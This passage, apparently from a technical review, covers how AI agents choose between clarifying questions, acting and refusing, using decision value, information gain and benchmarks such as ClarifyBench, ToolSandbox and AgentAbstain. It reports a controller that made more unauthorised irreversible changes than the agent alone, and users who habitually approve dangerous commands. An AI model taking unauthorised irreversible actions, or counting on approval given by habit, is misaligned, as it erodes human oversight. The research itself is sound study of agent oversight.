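When several parts of an action are doubtful, the least certain one is not always the best one to ask about, because the answer may not change what the agent does. In the meeting example, the attendee is the least certain part, at 0.60. But suppose the calendar contains only one meeting with anyone called Alex, and both Alex Chen and Alex Kim attend it. The agent will move the same meeting whichever name it writes, so asking "Which Alex do you mean?" would not help. Asking about the time could help, even though its confidence is 0.90, because a different answer would lead to a different action.

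In decision theory, a question's value of information is how much learning the answer before acting is expected to improve the decision.

### The value of a question

Now suppose that Chen and Kim have separate meetings with the user. The agent is sure of the date and the notification, and the time is either 15:00 (0.90) or 14:00 (0.10). If the doubts about the attendee and the time are independent, there are four possible calls:

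| Attendee | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Chen | 15:00 | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 |
| Alex Kim | 15:00 | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 |
| Alex Chen | 14:00 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Alex Kim | 14:00 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

If the agent acts now, it chooses Chen at 15:00 and has a 0.54 chance of being right. To find the value of a question, sort the candidates into groups according to the answer the user would give in each case. Then add up the highest probability in each group and subtract the highest probability now:

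value = Σ (highest probability in each answer group) − highest probability now

| Question | Highest probability in each group | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Alex? | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| What time? | 0.54, 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Which Alex, and what time? | 0.54, 0.36, 0.06, 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The sum is the chance that the agent chooses the right call after hearing the answer. The formula assumes that the user answers truthfully and that the right call is among the candidates.

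The combined question gains more than 0.36 + 0.06, because the right time doesn't help if the call has the wrong Alex. Once the user has chosen Chen, the two remaining calls have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, so asking about the time gains 0.10 instead of 0.06.

Adding another part to a question never lowers its value under this formula, so an agent also has to subtract a penalty for the user's effort. If the penalty is 0.05 per part, the combined question still scores higher, at 0.36 versus 0.31. If it is 0.15 per part, asking only about the attendee scores higher, at 0.21 versus 0.16.

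Here the least certain argument is also the best single one to ask about. This is always true when the parts are independent, every mistake is equally bad and every question is equally burdensome. In that case, the value of asking about a part with confidence m is the probability of the best call multiplied by (1 − m) / m, which rises as m falls.

The rule can fail when the parts depend on each other. Suppose Chen is free on Friday at 14:00 and 15:00, and Kim at 15:00 and 16:00. The agent assigns probabilities of 0.30 to Chen at 15:00, 0.20 to Chen at 14:00, and 0.25 to Kim at each of his times. Each attendee now has a probability of 0.50, and the most likely time, 15:00, has a probability of 0.55, so the rule picks the attendee. But asking about the attendee gains 0.25, while asking about the time gains 0.45, because an answer of 14:00 or 16:00 also reveals which Alex the user means.

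### SAGE-Agent

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use this formula to choose questions about tool calls. Their system, SAGE-Agent, works like this:

1. A language model reads the request and the tools' schemas and proposes possible calls. It can leave a parameter blank.
2. SAGE-Agent gives each call a score by multiplying together a certainty for every parameter. A filled parameter counts as 1. A blank one with k possible values counts as 1/k, and a blank one with unlimited possible values, such as free text, counts as 0.0001.
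3. The model writes several possible questions, each about one or more parameters. SAGE-Agent computes the value of each question. For each parameter the question covers, it subtracts 0.5 for every time it has already asked about that parameter.
4. It asks the question with the highest score and uses the reply to narrow the possible values.
5. It runs the best call when no question scores at least a tenth of that call's probability, when the call's probability passes a set threshold, or when it has used up its allowance of questions. If the call fails, it can ask about the error.

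With the four probabilities above, the best call has a probability of 0.54, so a question must score at least 0.054. Asking about the attendee scores 0.36. If the user answers "Chen", the best call's probability rises to 0.90 and the minimum score rises to 0.09. Asking about the time then scores 0.10, so the agent would ask that too, unless 0.90 is already high enough for it to act.

The 0.5 penalty makes repeated questions rare. A second question about the attendee can score high enough to be asked only while every call has a probability below about 0.45. In a test on 70 tasks of each type, adding the penalty reduced the number of questions by 18–27% and changed the accuracy measures by less than 3%. But the first question about any parameter carries no penalty, so SAGE-Agent would prefer the combined question about the attendee and the time whenever the model proposed it, however many parts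 it had.

### Results on ClarifyBench

Suri and colleagues tested the agent on ClarifyBench, their own benchmark, in which a language model plays the user. The tasks involve documents, vehicle controls, stock trading, travel and files, and need about four tool calls on average. Some requests are complete, some lack details, and some are impossible as stated. For the ambiguous document tasks, the researchers took successful calls, hid up to three arguments, and had GPT-4o write requests that left those details out.

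The table shows the results with GPT-4o. "Correct" is the share of tool calls that the agent completed with the right parameters. Suri and colleagues call this coverage, a term that elsewhere means the share of requests on which a system acts.

| Agent | Ambiguous: correct | Ambiguous: questions | Complete: correct | Complete: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that can ask | 42.88% | 2.68 | 61.17% | 2.15 |
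| ProCOT | 54.27% | 2.07 | 66.98% | 2.14 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.60% | 3.42 | 66.97% | 2.94 |
| Agent prompted with the schemas | 55.70% | 2.56 | 68.11% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.73% | 1.39 | 71.67% | 1.08 |

ProCOT prompts the model to look for ambiguities before it uses a tool. Active Task Disambiguation generates possible solutions and picks questions by the entropy of the expected replies.

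The reduction in questions is better supported than the gain in accuracy. On ambiguous tasks, the spread in accuracy is 22.1 points for SAGE-Agent and 24.5 for the agent prompted with the schemas. If these are standard deviations across the 213 ambiguous tasks and the two sets of results are independent, a gap of up to about 4.4 points could easily be chance, and the actual gap is 4.03. The same calculation for the number of questions gives a margin of about 0.4 per task, and the actual difference is 1.17. With Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, SAGE-Agent's accuracy was only 2.1 points higher than the next best method's.

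SAGE-Agent also asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was complete, about half as many as the other agents, but ideally it would ask none. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. Taken literally, it multiplies over every parameter, including optional ones, so a call that correctly leaves an optional parameter blank would still look uncertain.

In the final version, published in July 2026, Suri and colleagues report the same headline gains of 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks and 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. Both ranges are for GPT-4o, and the 7% is a relative increase, from 55.70% to 59.73%.

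Suri and colleagues also used the scores to train small models on When2Call, the test of when to call a tool. They weighted the reward for a tool call by the best call's probability, and the reward for a question by 1 minus that probability. This training raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 36.5% to 65.2%, while training without the weights raised it to 55.0%. These figures are for the model's written answers in the best of three training runs. When the researchers instead measured accuracy by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the options, it rose only from 34.5% to 35.9%.

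### Blank arguments and wrong arguments

SAGE-Agent's main limit is that it treats every filled argument as certain. If the model writes "Alex Chen", the attendee gets a certainty of 1, whether the model found the name in the request, guessed between two Alexes or misread "Alice Chan". Suri and colleagues prove that a call's score is 1 exactly when all its parameters have values. The original meeting call has values for all four parameters, so it would score 1 and the agent would have no reason to ask.

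The agent can detect the uncertainty only if the model leaves the attendee blank or proposes a second call with Alex Kim. Earlier tests showed that models often fill in missing values unasked and often miss a second reading. SAGE-Agent can choose well among the gaps that show in the model's output, but it can't find a value that the model has wrongly supplied. ClarifyBench's ambiguous requests suit SAGE-Agent because the researchers made many of them by removing values.

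Suri and colleagues say their method cleanly separates doubt about the request from doubt about the model. It does this by ignoring doubt about values the model has already filled in, so the separation holds only when those values are correct. Even with complete requests, SAGE-Agent got about 28% of calls wrong, and missing information can't explain those errors.

Counting options also gives poor probabilities for the blanks. Suppose the model leaves both the attendee and the time blank, with two possible Alexes and four possible hours. Each of the eight combinations gets a probability of 0.125. Asking about the time now gains 0.375 and asking about the attendee gains 0.125, which reverses the earlier ranking only because there are more hours than Alexes. An agent that knew most of this user's afternoon meetings start at 15:00 would ask about the attendee.

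Combining the value formula with a score for each argument would address both problems. The detectors and probes for tool calls produce such scores, but SAGE-Agent doesn't use them.

### Doubts that don't change the result

When Chen and Kim attend the same meeting, an agent can search the calendar under each name, get the same meeting both times, and learn that it doesn't need to ask which person the user meant. AskWise, the text-to-SQL system by Liang and colleagues, applies this idea to queries. It considers doubts about the user's meaning together with doubts about the data, and runs queries to see which doubts matter.

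In their example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order has no amount on record. The user might or might not want to count pending orders, and the missing amount might be $0 or $50. That gives four possibilities:

| Reading of the request | Pending order is $0 | Pending order is $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

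SQL skips missing values when it adds up a column, so both readings return $100 on the current data. A system that compares only those results would treat the two readings as equivalent. But asking about every missing value might send the user to look up an order they don't want to count.

AskWise asks about a choice only when it has found two possibilities that differ in that choice alone and give different results. With the pending order at $50, changing the reading changes the total from $150 to $100, so the reading matters. Comparing $150 in the top right with $100 in the bottom left would not show which choice changed the total, because both choices differ. AskWise stops as soon as it has determined that all the remaining possibilities give the same result. If the user says "completed orders only", it can return $100 without the missing amount.

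When several choices matter, AskWise can rank them by counting pairs of possibilities that give different results. It picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most such pairs. The aim is to settle the result, even if some facts behind it remain unknown.

The rule about changing one choice at a time also handles cases where no single answer seems to help. Liang and colleagues discuss a result that is the exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no facts, which is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose a shop has $100 in sales and a $20 refund. The shop may record the refund as +20 or −20, and the query may need to add or subtract that column. The total is $80 if the query adds −20 or subtracts +20, and $120 if it adds +20 or subtracts −20.

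If every combination is equally likely, the total has an even chance of being $80 or $120. Settling either fact alone leaves those chances even, so each question has a value of zero by the formula above, as would a question about the colour of the shop's door. But the two facts together determine the total. AskWise can distinguish them from the door's colour because reversing the sign of the refund, with everything else held fixed, changes the total. In Liang and colleagues' XOR test, half of the usual ranking method's questions were about irrelevant facts, and requiring a pair of contrasting results eliminated all of those questions.

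### How many questions AskWise saves

Liang and colleagues tested several policies on 120 artificial sales tasks. Each task had one doubt about the user's meaning and three about duplicate records, which makes 16 possibilities. They ran each policy on every task 16 times, with a different possibility true each time, for 1,920 episodes per policy.

| Policy | Questions per episode | Queries run per episode | Wrong answers |
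|---|---|---|---|
| Run one query and return its result | 0 | 1 | 580 |
| Ask about everything | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Run every possibility, then ask what matters | 0.81 | 16 | 0 |
| Ask as soon as a choice is known to matter | 0.84 | 13.18 | 0 |
| Wait until the best question is certain | 0.81 | 13.80 | 0 |

Acting on a single query gave a wrong answer in 30% of episodes. Asking about everything gave no wrong answers, but 79.11% of the questions were irrelevant to the result. AskWise avoided nearly all of those irrelevant questions by running about 13 more queries. If one question counts as ten queries, asking about everything takes the equivalent of 41 queries per episode, and the quickest version of AskWise takes 21.54. Waiting to be sure of the best question is worthwhile only if one question counts as more than about 25 queries.

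Each extra yes-or-no doubt doubles the number of possibilities, so 20 doubts would give over a million. To be certain none of the doubts matters, AskWise normally has to run every remaining possibility. Liang and colleagues found a shortcut for scores that add up in a simple way, but most queries don't have that structure.

The method also needs actions that are safe to try. A database can run 13 read-only queries without changing anything, but an agent can't move a meeting in several ways to see which uncertainties affect the result. It would have to compare the likely effects of the candidate calls, for example by searching for the meeting that each one would move.

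### Readings that agree only for now

The revenue example matters in practice only if different readings often give the same result on the current data and different results later. To see whether this can happen, Liang and colleagues took questions from AmbiQT that are ambiguous between two similar columns. They ran both reference queries, swapped two values in one of the columns and ran the queries again. The queries agreed on the original data in all 1,206 usable cases and disagreed after the swap in 424 of them (35%).

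A system that merges readings whenever their results match would have treated all of these questions as clear. This is harmless if the user wants a one-time answer and the data is correct. It is riskier if the user saves the query for a weekly report, because the readings may give different results on next week's data. The 35% doesn't estimate how often this happens in real databases, because the researchers chose the swaps artificially.

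The researchers also had two language models write up to four readings for each of 155 questions, then removed duplicates by comparing results either on the original database alone or on both versions. Using both versions increased the share of reference answers recovered by 8.71 percentage points for one model and 10.00 for the other. However, about 30% of the reference answers were missing before the researchers removed any duplicates, and AskWise can't ask about a reading that no model has proposed.

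*Data-Aware Socratic Query Refinement in Database Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes questions based on a model's confidence, because they can refine the wording of a request without narrowing the results. For instance, a model may be unsure whether "staff" refers to a table called `employees` or one called `personnel`. If the second table is a copy of the first, the user has no reason to care which one the model uses.

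### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty, without considering what the agent will do afterwards. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is the entropy of the candidates now minus their average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(candidates) − Σ P(answer) × H(candidates given that answer)

*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this to SQL. The system generates several queries with probabilities, compares them piece by piece, and treats each difference as a possible question. After the user answers, it deletes the queries that conflict with the answer and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

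One of their examples is "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales." The system has four candidates:

| Columns to show | Joined after the start of | Departments | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2020 | Sales | 0.4 |
| ID and name | 2020 | Sales | 0.2 |
| All | 2021 | Sales | 0.2 |
| ID and name | 2021 | Sales and marketing | 0.2 |

The entropy is 1.922 bits. If the user says only sales counts, which has a probability of 0.8, three candidates remain, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. If marketing counts too, only one remains, with an entropy of 0. The average entropy after the answer is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2 bits, so asking about departments reduces the entropy by 0.722 bits on average. The questions about columns and dates each split the probability 0.6 to 0.4, and each reduces the entropy by 0.971 bits on average.

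Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 290 Spider questions for which the most likely query had a probability below 0.7. Choosing what to ask by expected information gain produced a correct result 76.6% of the time. The best alternative, information gain with all answers treated as equally likely, reached 73.4%, a difference of about nine queries. Asking at random reached 70.1%, and asking about the least probable choices first reached 65.5%. With the same parser, the order of questions changed accuracy by up to 11 points. But a probability below 0.7 can also result from the model's difficulty with a clear question, so the test doesn't measure ambiguity alone.

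### Training an agent to ask informative questions

Information gain can also serve as a reward in training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. After each tool call, the small model reads the result and either asks the user a question or asks nothing.

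The reward compares two probabilities of the user's true goal, which the researchers have as a written description:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

L is the number of tokens in the goal. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable, zero if the model asks nothing, and can be negative if the question is distracting. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the small model could have been rewarded for vague ones.

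The test was a version of τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which shoppers and airline passengers make vague requests. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps overall. An untrained Qwen3-8B asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell slightly, to 23.0%.

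Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the shop tasks. The airline result is encouraging because the small model had trained only on shop tasks, but there were just 50 airline tasks. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success was highest at intermediate limits and fell at higher ones. They attribute the drop to irrelevant material in the conversation.

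At least the weaker agents failed mainly for reasons other than missing information. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate was only 18% when it received the user's full intention at the start, compared with 15.4% for vague requests. The trained model's questions raised the rate to 17.8%, recovering almost all of the possible gain.

Computing the reward requires knowing the user's true goal, which researchers know in a simulation but a company doesn't know for live customers. The small model also asks only after it receives the result of a tool call, so it can't prevent a harmful first call.

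### When information gain and decision value disagree

Entropy measures uncertainty about which candidate is right. It takes no account of how much a mistake matters. In the sales example, the wrong columns would show the right people with a few details too many or too few, whereas the wrong date would put the wrong people on the list. Suppose a perfect query is worth 1, a query with the right people but the wrong columns is worth 0.9, and a query with the wrong people is worth 0. The value of each question is then as follows:

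| Question | Information gain | Value if every mistake is equally bad | Value if wrong columns cost only 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which columns? | 0.971 bits | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2020 or 2021? | 0.971 bits | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Include marketing? | 0.722 bits | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The top right figure is the expected gain from asking about columns. Without asking, the agent's best query is the first candidate, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 for being perfect plus 0.2 × 0.9 for having the right people, or 0.58. Asking about columns raises the expected value to 0.60, with 0.4 from one answer and 0.2 from the other, so the gain is 0.02. This question ties for first on information gain, but it is by far the least useful of the three.

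The two measures can disagree even when every mistake is equally bad. Suppose the meeting the user means is one with Alex Chen (probability 0.40), one with Alex Kim (0.28), or one of eight group meetings that an Alex attends (0.04 each). Asking "Is it a group meeting?" gains 0.90 bits of information, and asking "Is it with Alex Kim?" gains 0.86. But the agent has only a 0.44 chance of choosing the right meeting after the group question, compared with 0.68 after the question about Kim.

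If the agent can ask a second yes-or-no question, the order reverses. An agent that starts with group meetings can next separate Chen from Kim, or divide the eight group meetings in two, and reach 0.76, compared with only 0.72 if it starts with Kim. The value formula accounts for only one question, so it suits an agent that will act on the next answer. Information gain is a rough guide to how quickly a longer series of questions will identify the right candidate.

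### Including the stakes

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a utility to every combination of action and user goal. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, estimates how much each question would raise that utility, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If the result isn't positive for any question, the agent acts. SAGE-Agent's formula is the special case in which the right call has utility 1 and every other call has utility 0.

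The researchers compared two guessing games to show the effect of stakes. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a patient's messages earned 10. Suppose the agent is 90% sure in both games, and one more question would make it certain but deduct 0.2 points. Before that deduction, the question raises the expected score by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points in the animal game, so the agent should guess, and by 0.1 × 10 = 1 point in the disease game, so it should ask. A rule that asks whenever confidence is below 0.95 would ask in both games.

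*Asking What Matters* (2026) estimates the stakes from experiments instead of setting them by hand. It measures how much different kinds of missing information reduce success on software engineering tasks, then trains a model to ask about the kinds that matter most.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on the guessing games, flight recommendations and a simulated online shop. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives had the advantage of settings tuned to each task and to the penalty for asking a question. Both exceptions had high penalties. The table shows average points in the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting these penalties.

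| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its points | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0.00 | −0.96 |

With accurate probabilities, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when it expects a net gain. The −0.96 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities came from prompting, and Dong and colleagues found them less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

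Overconfidence can cause the opposite error, where an agent asks too rarely even if it applies the value formula correctly. If the agent gives Alex Chen a probability of 0.90 when the true figure is 0.60, asking which Alex the user means appears to gain at most 0.10 instead of 0.40.

It is also hard to estimate how much effort a question will take to answer. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, but a user can answer "Alex Chen or Alex Kim?" in a second, while for a question about a column called `T-BIL` they may have to look up what the name means.

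## A targeted question compared with refusing the whole action

An agent that doubts one argument of a call can refuse the whole call or ask about that argument. If only "Alex" is in doubt, asking seems clearly better, because refusing also throws away a correct date, time and notification. But the case for asking rests on four premises:

1. Errors are concentrated in a few components.
2. The system can find those components.
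3. The user can answer a question about them correctly.
4. The answer repairs the whole action.

All four can fail. How often they have to hold depends on the cost of mistakes and questions.

### The choice in points

Take the version of the meeting example in which the agent is sure of the date and the notification. The attendee is Alex Chen (0.60) or Alex Kim (0.40), and the time is 15:00 (0.90) or 14:00 (0.10). Suppose a correct action is worth 1 point, a wrong one −2 and refusal 0, and each question costs 0.4. If p is the chance that the call is right, executing it is worth

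p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

before subtracting the cost of any questions.

| Choice | Chance of the right call | Cost of questions | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.54 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Refuse | (no call) | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about the attendee, then act | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Ask about the time, then act | 0.60 | 0.4 | −0.60 |
| Ask about both, then act | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Asking only about the attendee is best. Adding a question about the time would gain 0.30 points but lose 0.40. Asking only about the time is worse than acting without asking, since the user has spent effort and the agent still doesn't know which Alex to choose. An agent that sometimes asks about the wrong argument must therefore ask about the attendee more than two thirds of the time to do better than refusing.

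The values in the table also hold only if the user always answers correctly. If users name the right attendee only 85% of the time, the chance of the right call after the question is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. The expected value is then 3 × 0.765 − 2 − 0.4, or about −0.11, so refusing is better. The break-even accuracy is 2.4 / 2.7, or about 89%.

Refusal may be worth less than 0, since the user still has a meeting to move. If refusal is worth −0.2 points, asking is better than refusing whenever users are right more than about 81% of the time. The value-of-information rule from Dong and colleagues compares only asking and acting, but a developer could add refusal as another action with a fixed value.

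### How concentrated the errors are

Evidence from SQL mostly supports the first premise. In *SPLASH*, the collection of corrections to wrong queries, most of the wrong queries were within three edits of the reference. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) sorts the mistakes of four parsers on Spider by the clause or keyword they affect. For the best parser, which used GPT-4, 42% of wrong queries had an error in WHERE, 31% in SELECT and 20% in JOIN. The shares for all 13 categories add up to 136%, so the average wrong query had errors in about 1.4 categories. For the other three parsers, the average was between 1.1 and 1.2. The study left out Spider's hardest questions, where errors may be more spread out.

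Tool calls show a similar pattern. *Agent Seer* (2026) reports that all the arguments were correct in 42% of its generated records and only some were correct in another 57%. Parameter names and types were usually right, and inaccurate values were the main cause of failure.

An error in one clause can involve several linked mistakes. One Spider question is "How many games are played for all students?" The correct query adds up the column `gamesplayed` in the table `Sportsinfo`, but the GPT-4 parser counted `GameID` in `Plays_Games`, so the function, column and table were all wrong. If the agent asked only whether to count or add, and the user chose adding, the repaired query would add up identification numbers.

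Omissions are a bigger problem for targeted questions. About a third of the GPT-4 parser's wrong queries had a missing or unnecessary clause or keyword. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examines three models on requests that need several function calls. The models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 5.5%, 10% and 36% of requests. On another 10%, 10% and 7%, they made the right number of calls but got a function or, more often, a value wrong. Missing calls were therefore the third model's main problem, and no question about an argument would reveal a missing call.

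### Whether the agent asks at the right moment

Some detectors are accurate enough for the meeting example, which requires naming the right argument two thirds of the time. On familiar tasks, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's adapter named exactly the right argument more than 80% of the time. Other detectors are far from accurate enough. Hasson and Guo's detector was only slightly better than guessing at telling wrong columns from right ones.

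An agent that finds a real doubt may still have a better option than asking about it. Lin and colleagues distinguish the chance that a task will fail from the "intervention advantage", how much stepping in now would improve the outcome. Measuring that advantage requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which ordinary logs don't record.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of action in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. They saved the simulation's state at 1,036 decision points and tried each available kind of action from each saved state. The agent could ask the user a question, search without changing anything, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. After that one turn, it finished the task without further control. The score rewarded success and deducted points for interaction and for irreversible actions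 taken without the required authorisation.

The next table compares several policies with the best single kind of action for each division of the data.

| Policy | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Controller trained on these outcomes | +0.009 |
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Always make a reversible change | −0.039 |
| Adapted version of SAGE-Agent's rule | −0.055 |
| Choose at random | −0.063 |
| Always ask | −0.165 |
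| Always make an irreversible change | −0.210 |

Always asking did almost as badly as always making an irreversible change, while always searching was close to the best fixed choice. An agent can often look up the information it lacks. Other gaps, according to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, are matters of preference or intent "that only the user can settle".

The trained controller's advantage was tiny, and its training data was noisy. When the researchers repeated the runs, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Leaving the controller on throughout a task lowered ToolSandbox's overall score by 0.071. Handing control back to the agent after the controller had chosen the same kind of action three times in a row raised the score by 0.034. Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.77. The better version of the controller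 also made more unauthorised irreversible changes than the agent did alone, so its higher score doesn't mean it was safer. The experiment is evidence against asking too often, but it doesn't show whether refusing would work better, because none of the policies could refuse.

### Whether users can answer, and whether the answer helps

In Reliable Text-to-SQL, people helped choose tables and columns accurately enough that asking them worked much better than abstaining, but MISP's real users produced far less improvement than its simulated ones. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites an earlier study in which interactive repair tools were not significantly more accurate or faster than editing the SQL by hand. That comparison matters only for people who can edit SQL, since other users may have no alternative to answering questions.

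A correct answer may also come too late. In a simulation by Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, a script played an expert annotator, supplying the correct token whenever the parser's confidence fell below a threshold. The parser then continued, but the resulting program still counted as wrong if the parser had already made a confident mistake.

Raising the threshold made more programs correct, but the number of interventions grew at about the same rate. At higher thresholds, the correct token was more often among the parser's top five choices, so a person could have picked it from a short list. The simulation tests questions about single parts, but it assumes that the annotator is never wrong.

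### Asking "Did you mean...?"

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also ran a test with people, using the 100 low-confidence SMCalFlow programs described earlier. Their system, DidYouMean, shows the user a plain-English paraphrase of a program and asks them to accept or reject it. A language model writes several paraphrases, and the system picks the one most likely to make the parser produce the same program again.

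Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared each paraphrase with the original request and the conversation before it. Three workers judged each example, and the majority judgment was used. All three agreed on 79% of examples.

| Policy | Coverage | Risk | Right programs run | Wrong programs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 1.00 | 0.67 | 33 | 67 |
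| Reject confidence below 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 16 | 16 |
| Run programs whose paraphrase the user accepts | 0.68 | 0.54 | 31 | 37 |
| Parse the accepted paraphrase and run the result | 0.68 | 0.41 | 40 | 28 |

The workers accepted 31 of the 33 correct programs, so confirmation prevented nearly all the unnecessary refusals. But they also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Parsing the accepted paraphrases, instead of running the original programs, reduced the number of wrong programs run to 28 and raised the number of correct ones to 40, more than the parser had produced from the original requests. One possible reason is that paraphrasing removes typos and unusual wording.

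Whether this is better than refusing depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Suppose we ignore the burden of confirmation, and a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good. Parsing the accepted paraphrases then scores 40 − 28 = 12 points over the 100 requests, and the confidence threshold scores 0. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, both policies score −16, and refusing all 100 requests would be better. The requests were unusually difficult, and the parser got two thirds of them wrong, so these totals don't apply to ordinary use.

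The study supports asking over refusing when mistakes do little harm, but the user accepts or rejects a whole program, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of asking about one part. A paraphrase such as "Move the meeting with Alex to Friday at 3 pm" would look right to someone who meant Alex Kim, even if the program had chosen Alex Chen. A question that names both people would let the user catch the error.

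In a separate study, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme let people choose from a list of up to ten paraphrases. They sampled another 100 requests, this time across the full range of confidence. Participants rewrote 7 and chose from the list for the other 93. The parser's first choice was right for 54 of those 93. Participants fixed 5 wrong programs and broke 4 correct ones, for a net gain of one.

Many of the bad choices involved paraphrases that looked equivalent but came from slightly different programs. Participants did worst at medium confidence, where they often chose the wrong paraphrase. At high confidence they usually had only one or two options. Showing only the part that differs between paraphrases might make choosing easier, if the difference is meaningful to the user.

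### When refusal is better

Higher stakes don't automatically favour refusal. If a wrong move loses 4 points instead of 2, asking about the attendee alone is worth 0.10, but asking about both the attendee and the time is still worth 0.20, provided the user is always right. But suppose the action can't be undone, a mistake loses 10 points, and the user answers each question correctly 95% of the time. After both questions, the agent has about a 0.90 chance of acting correctly, and the expected value is −0.87. Even without any penalty for asking, the expected value would be −0.07, so the agent should refuse.

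Refusal can also be better when the agent has several doubts about an action. Each question subtracts 0.4 points, so three subtract 1.2, which is more than a correct action earns. One answer may settle several linked doubts, but it can also leave the others unresolved, as in the query about students' games. When an action needs that much repair, the agent could decline it and ask the user to restate the request.

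Other requests are impossible, so no answer to a targeted question can help. In *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling models and agents, the right response is to call no tool. In text-to-SQL, *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) includes questions about information that the database doesn't hold, such as the attendance capacity of shows, and requests that need more than SQL. Half of its test questions are impossible.

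Lee and colleagues' scoring resembles the meeting example. A system earns 1 point for a correct query or for declining an impossible question, 0 for declining a possible one, and −c for any other query. Declining every question scores 50%. With c = 10, only 2 of 56 results (14 systems on four datasets) beat that, and the better of the two was 51.4%. On questions about flights, one system scored 88.9% with no penalty for mistakes and −2.5% with a penalty of 10. These are 2024 systems, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes. The study also left out questions that need clarification, so its results compare refusing only with answering.

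Agents often fail to notice when they should refuse or ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, while the other has a small change that gives the agent a reason to hold back, such as a missing parameter, contradictory instructions or a broken tool. On the changed task, either refusing or asking for clarification counts as correct.

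The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should not. They were no more careful when an action would change something, correctly holding back on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for information. When the problem appeared during the task, 74% of failures came after it was visible to the agent in a tool's result. A better policy for choosing between questions and refusals won't help in these cases, because the agent doesn't recognise that it has a choice to make.

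Sometimes the user isn't there to answer a question. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes users who let the coding agent work alone for more than forty minutes. Until the user returns, asking has the same effect as refusing, because the action doesn't happen. The agent can save the question and continue with other work, but the calendar may have changed by the time the user answers, so the agent would need to check the meeting and the free times again.

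### Approval by habit

People may also answer without thinking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many permission prompts that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

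A controlled test with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. One prompt in each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automatic checks.

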